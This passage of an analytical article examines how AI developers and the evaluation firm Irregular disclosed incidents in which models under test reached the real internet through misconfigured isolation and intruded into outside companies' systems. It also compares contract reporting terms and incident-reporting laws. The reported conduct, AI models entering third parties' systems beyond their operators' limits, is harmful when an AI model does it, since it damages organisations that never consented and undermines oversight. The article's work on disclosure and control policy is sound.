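| Meta | Not stated | From Irregular in late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August, after a press report |
| Google | May | From Irregular, late July | 18 September, after a press report |

If Irregular first heard on 27 July, it warned OpenAI within about two days, which is fairly quick. The earlier delay is more concerning. Anthropic stopped its own tests on the Thursday but didn't notify Irregular until the Monday, so if another developer was running the same tests that weekend, its models may still have had internet access. Anthropic describes the review as a collaboration with Irregular, though, so the two may have been in contact informally before the formal notice.

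The UK's AI Security Institute, another outside tester, had a similar problem that summer. It started an evaluation on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on, and security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute contained the activity within about an hour, but didn't tell OpenAI, one of whose models was involved, until 3 August. It found the problem much faster than Irregular did but, once it had, apparently took longer to report it.

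### Why Google waited

Meta confirmed its incident only after the news site The Information reported it, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. Google confirmed its incident 50 days after Anthropic's disclosure, following a Wall Street Journal story, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

Google had not thought it was required to disclose the incidents publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Antena 3, retelling a Guardian report, says this was because the companies suffered no damage. Google said the model had stopped by itself in all three cases, and that Google had notified the authorities and made sure the three companies knew.

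If all that is right, the people who most needed to know were told privately, and a public statement would have directly protected few others. But Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI had published an account of a different one. A developer that tells only the affected companies doesn't give other developers that reason to check their tests. Silence also made the fault look smaller, because for about six weeks the public knew of three affected clients when there were at least four.

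The number of affected organisations is still uncertain. Anthropic described three, Google three, and OpenAI and Meta one each, but some of these may be the same organisation. A fictional company in Irregular's tests had the same name as a real website, and Irregular says that several clients' models targeted that site. Its owner could have received separate notices from several companies, each describing only part of what happened. A vendor that runs a shared environment is in the best position to send one complete notice instead.

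### Irregular's account

On 7 August a reporter asked Irregular whether the clients already named were the only ones affected. The company replied that its investigation was continuing and that it couldn't "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said it had notified Google roughly a week before the reporter asked. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but it was by then the only company that knew how many clients were involved.

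Irregular published its findings a week later. It wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet commented. Later in the post, it said it had given only "some of the relevant parties" time to finish their disclosures. A reader in August could easily have concluded from the opening that there was no fourth client.

Irregular also argued in the post that the disclosures all concerned the same issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents into one. Although Irregular's description is reasonable for an engineer, who may have only one fault to repair, it works badly for notification because each organisation that a model entered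 needs to know what happened to its own systems.

Irregular and Anthropic also give conflicting accounts of the cause. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. If Anthropic is right, a vendor that searched only the records of one scenario could miss clients who had used the others. Irregular may mean that a single network setting caused all three incidents, but its post focuses on the scenario with the duplicated name.

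In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said the controls meant to isolate the tests had not been set up as intended, and that the company had solved the problem "during the same day". That presumably means the day Irregular learned of it, since the earliest runs were in April. Bloomberg reported in *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* that he had disclosed few technical details, and that his 11,000-word post in August was about the future of AI security instead.

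Irregular has promised a white paper on running such tests safely, but doesn't appear to have published it. Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder, said in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* that the company was shifting its focus from what had happened to how the industry should prepare. Other evaluators could prepare better if they knew which setting was wrong and who was responsible for checking it.

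### OpenAI's terms for reporting incidents

OpenAI's measures for professional services firms set deadlines for closing accounts and also include rules on reporting. Nothing public indicates that these measures applied to Irregular's work, and an evaluation partner may well have a different contract.

Under these terms, a firm must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of becoming aware of a security incident. Weekends count towards this deadline, unlike the one for closing accounts. The firm must include any information it can reasonably provide that OpenAI may need for its own legal notices. If the incident involves data or systems of OpenAI or its customers, the firm must not tell customers, regulators, affected people or any other outsider about it unless OpenAI directs it to or the law requires it. OpenAI controls the timing and content of notices, except where the law requires otherwise.

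There are good reasons for such a rule. Suppose Daniel's firm discovers that somebody has used his old account, but can't yet tell which files the intruder opened. If it emails every customer immediately, it may alarm some who lost nothing and give others incorrect details. It could also alert the intruder before anyone has closed the account. OpenAI can compare the firm's logs with its own and knows what it has promised each customer, so it can send one accurate notice.

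The main objection is that a vendor working for several developers needs OpenAI's permission to tell its other clients about a fault it finds through its work for OpenAI. It also needs permission to tell the owner of a website that an OpenAI model has entered. OpenAI might give permission within an hour, but the terms set no deadline for it to decide.

The definition of an incident includes the systems the firm itself uses for the work, but the ban on telling others doesn't mention them. The firm could therefore probably tell another client that its own test environment had been open to the internet since April. However, OpenAI's confidential data includes everything the firm produces for OpenAI, which would include test transcripts. If the firm had found the fault by reading those transcripts, a cautious lawyer might still advise it to wait for OpenAI's permission.

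It is also unclear whether a fault like Irregular's would trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline. The definition covers unauthorised access to the data and systems involved in the work. In Irregular's case, the models were authorised to use the test environment and went from it into other people's systems. A different clause fits better, because it requires a firm to report any gap in its security measures "without delay", and those measures include blocking all network traffic that the firm hasn't approved. But "without delay" is less precise than 24 hours, and the firm first has to notice the gap.

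The terms also require a firm to repay OpenAI's reasonable costs of responding to an incident, up to any limit in the contract. That gives the firm a reason to prevent incidents, but also to call an unclear event a technical fault.

The measures don't specify whether a vendor's duty to report to a client continues after the work ends, although the main contract might. If a developer stopped using a vendor in May, and the vendor discovered in July that April's tests had been faulty, the developer would need the warning as much as any current client. An agreement should state that the duty continues and give a contact address that will still work after the staff who ran the project have left.

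### Warning a vendor's other clients

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary from October, proposes requiring evaluators to notify every client whose tests used a faulty environment, even if the fault was found during another client's tests. It argues that most contracts require notice only when something goes wrong in the client's own engagement. Under such a contract, Irregular could have told Anthropic everything without being required to notify Google.

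The evaluator can warn clients about a faulty environment only if it knows who used it. SC Media therefore recommends that it keep a dated record of every run, including the environment's version, its actual network access and the systems the model was supposed to attack. When somebody finds a fault, an engineer can search those records for the faulty version and get a list of clients within minutes. Without them, the engineer has to reconstruct months of tests from whatever logs remain, and OpenAI's terms allow a firm to delete its security logs after a year.

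A client should also be able to ask whether any of its past tests used a particular configuration. This would help small clients most, because a large AI developer can usually get an answer by calling the evaluator's chief executive.

A duty to warn clients about faults could lead to so many warnings that clients stop reading them. SC Media would limit the duty to serious faults in a configuration that the client's tests used. A warning might also breach confidentiality by revealing that a rival is testing an unreleased model. The evaluator can usually avoid this by describing the environment and the dates without naming the client whose tests exposed the fault.

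OpenAI could solve most of the problem by adding an exception to its terms that lets a firm warn other clients immediately about a fault in shared systems, provided the firm leaves out OpenAI's name and data. OpenAI would benefit too, because the next fault might appear first in a competitor's tests. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI promised clearer processes for notification and escalation in outside testing, but its post gave no deadlines.

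In May, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. Its report identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

### What the law requires

The main AI laws require the developer, not the vendor, to report incidents, and it's doubtful that any of them required a report of the Irregular incidents.

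In the EU, the AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing compliance, adds deadlines for a first report, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta declined, but the Act can still apply to it.

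The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. An incident at a vendor can therefore be reportable, but the developer isn't late just because the vendor took three months to notice it. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 29 July. Whether that deadline applied depends partly on whether the breaches were "serious". The Act also excludes testing before a model's release unless it takes place in real-world conditions, and it's unclear whether a simulation that reaches the real internet by accident meets that description.

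California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and covers, among other things, a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Nothing reported about Irregular's tests seems to meet it.

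California's list of reportable incidents includes the theft of model weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a former contractor published a retained copy of a model, the developer would not have to report it under that heading unless someone was injured or killed. The Office of Emergency Services also accepts reports from the public, so a vendor could report an incident itself, but the law doesn't require vendors to.

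New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has happened. Its definition of an incident largely follows California's, so developers would report sooner but would not have to report many more incidents like those at Irregular.

Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would not clearly fill the gap. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would mainly require developers to submit advanced models to a government testing programme. The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act would restrict states' power to regulate AI, which could weaken the state reporting rules. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

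For now, the federal government relies mostly on voluntary guidance. On 16 October NIST and two US security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI, which they call "super intelligence". They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in The National Law Review, explains that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the system is the target. The agencies' definition describes the Irregular incidents better than OpenAI's does.

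The guidance is also meant for any organisation that tests such agents, including evaluators like Irregular, though they face no penalty for ignoring it. Under the guidance, they should share details of incidents and near misses with the agencies and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga complains that NIST's guidance isn't written for the outside organisations that agents break into. The co-founder points out that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a separate breach. Mitiga sells help with incidents, but the complaint is fair, because an organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion depends on the developer or vendor to tell it.

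Privacy law covers these organisations better, but only when personal data is involved. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a vendor that handles personal data for a developer must tell the developer about a breach without undue delay. The developer must then normally notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. These rules would apply if a labelling vendor lost users' conversations.

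A company whose database a model entered from Irregular's tests is in a different position, because it was not a client of any company involved. If the regulation covers it, it would itself have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's account became aware when Anthropic contacted them in July.
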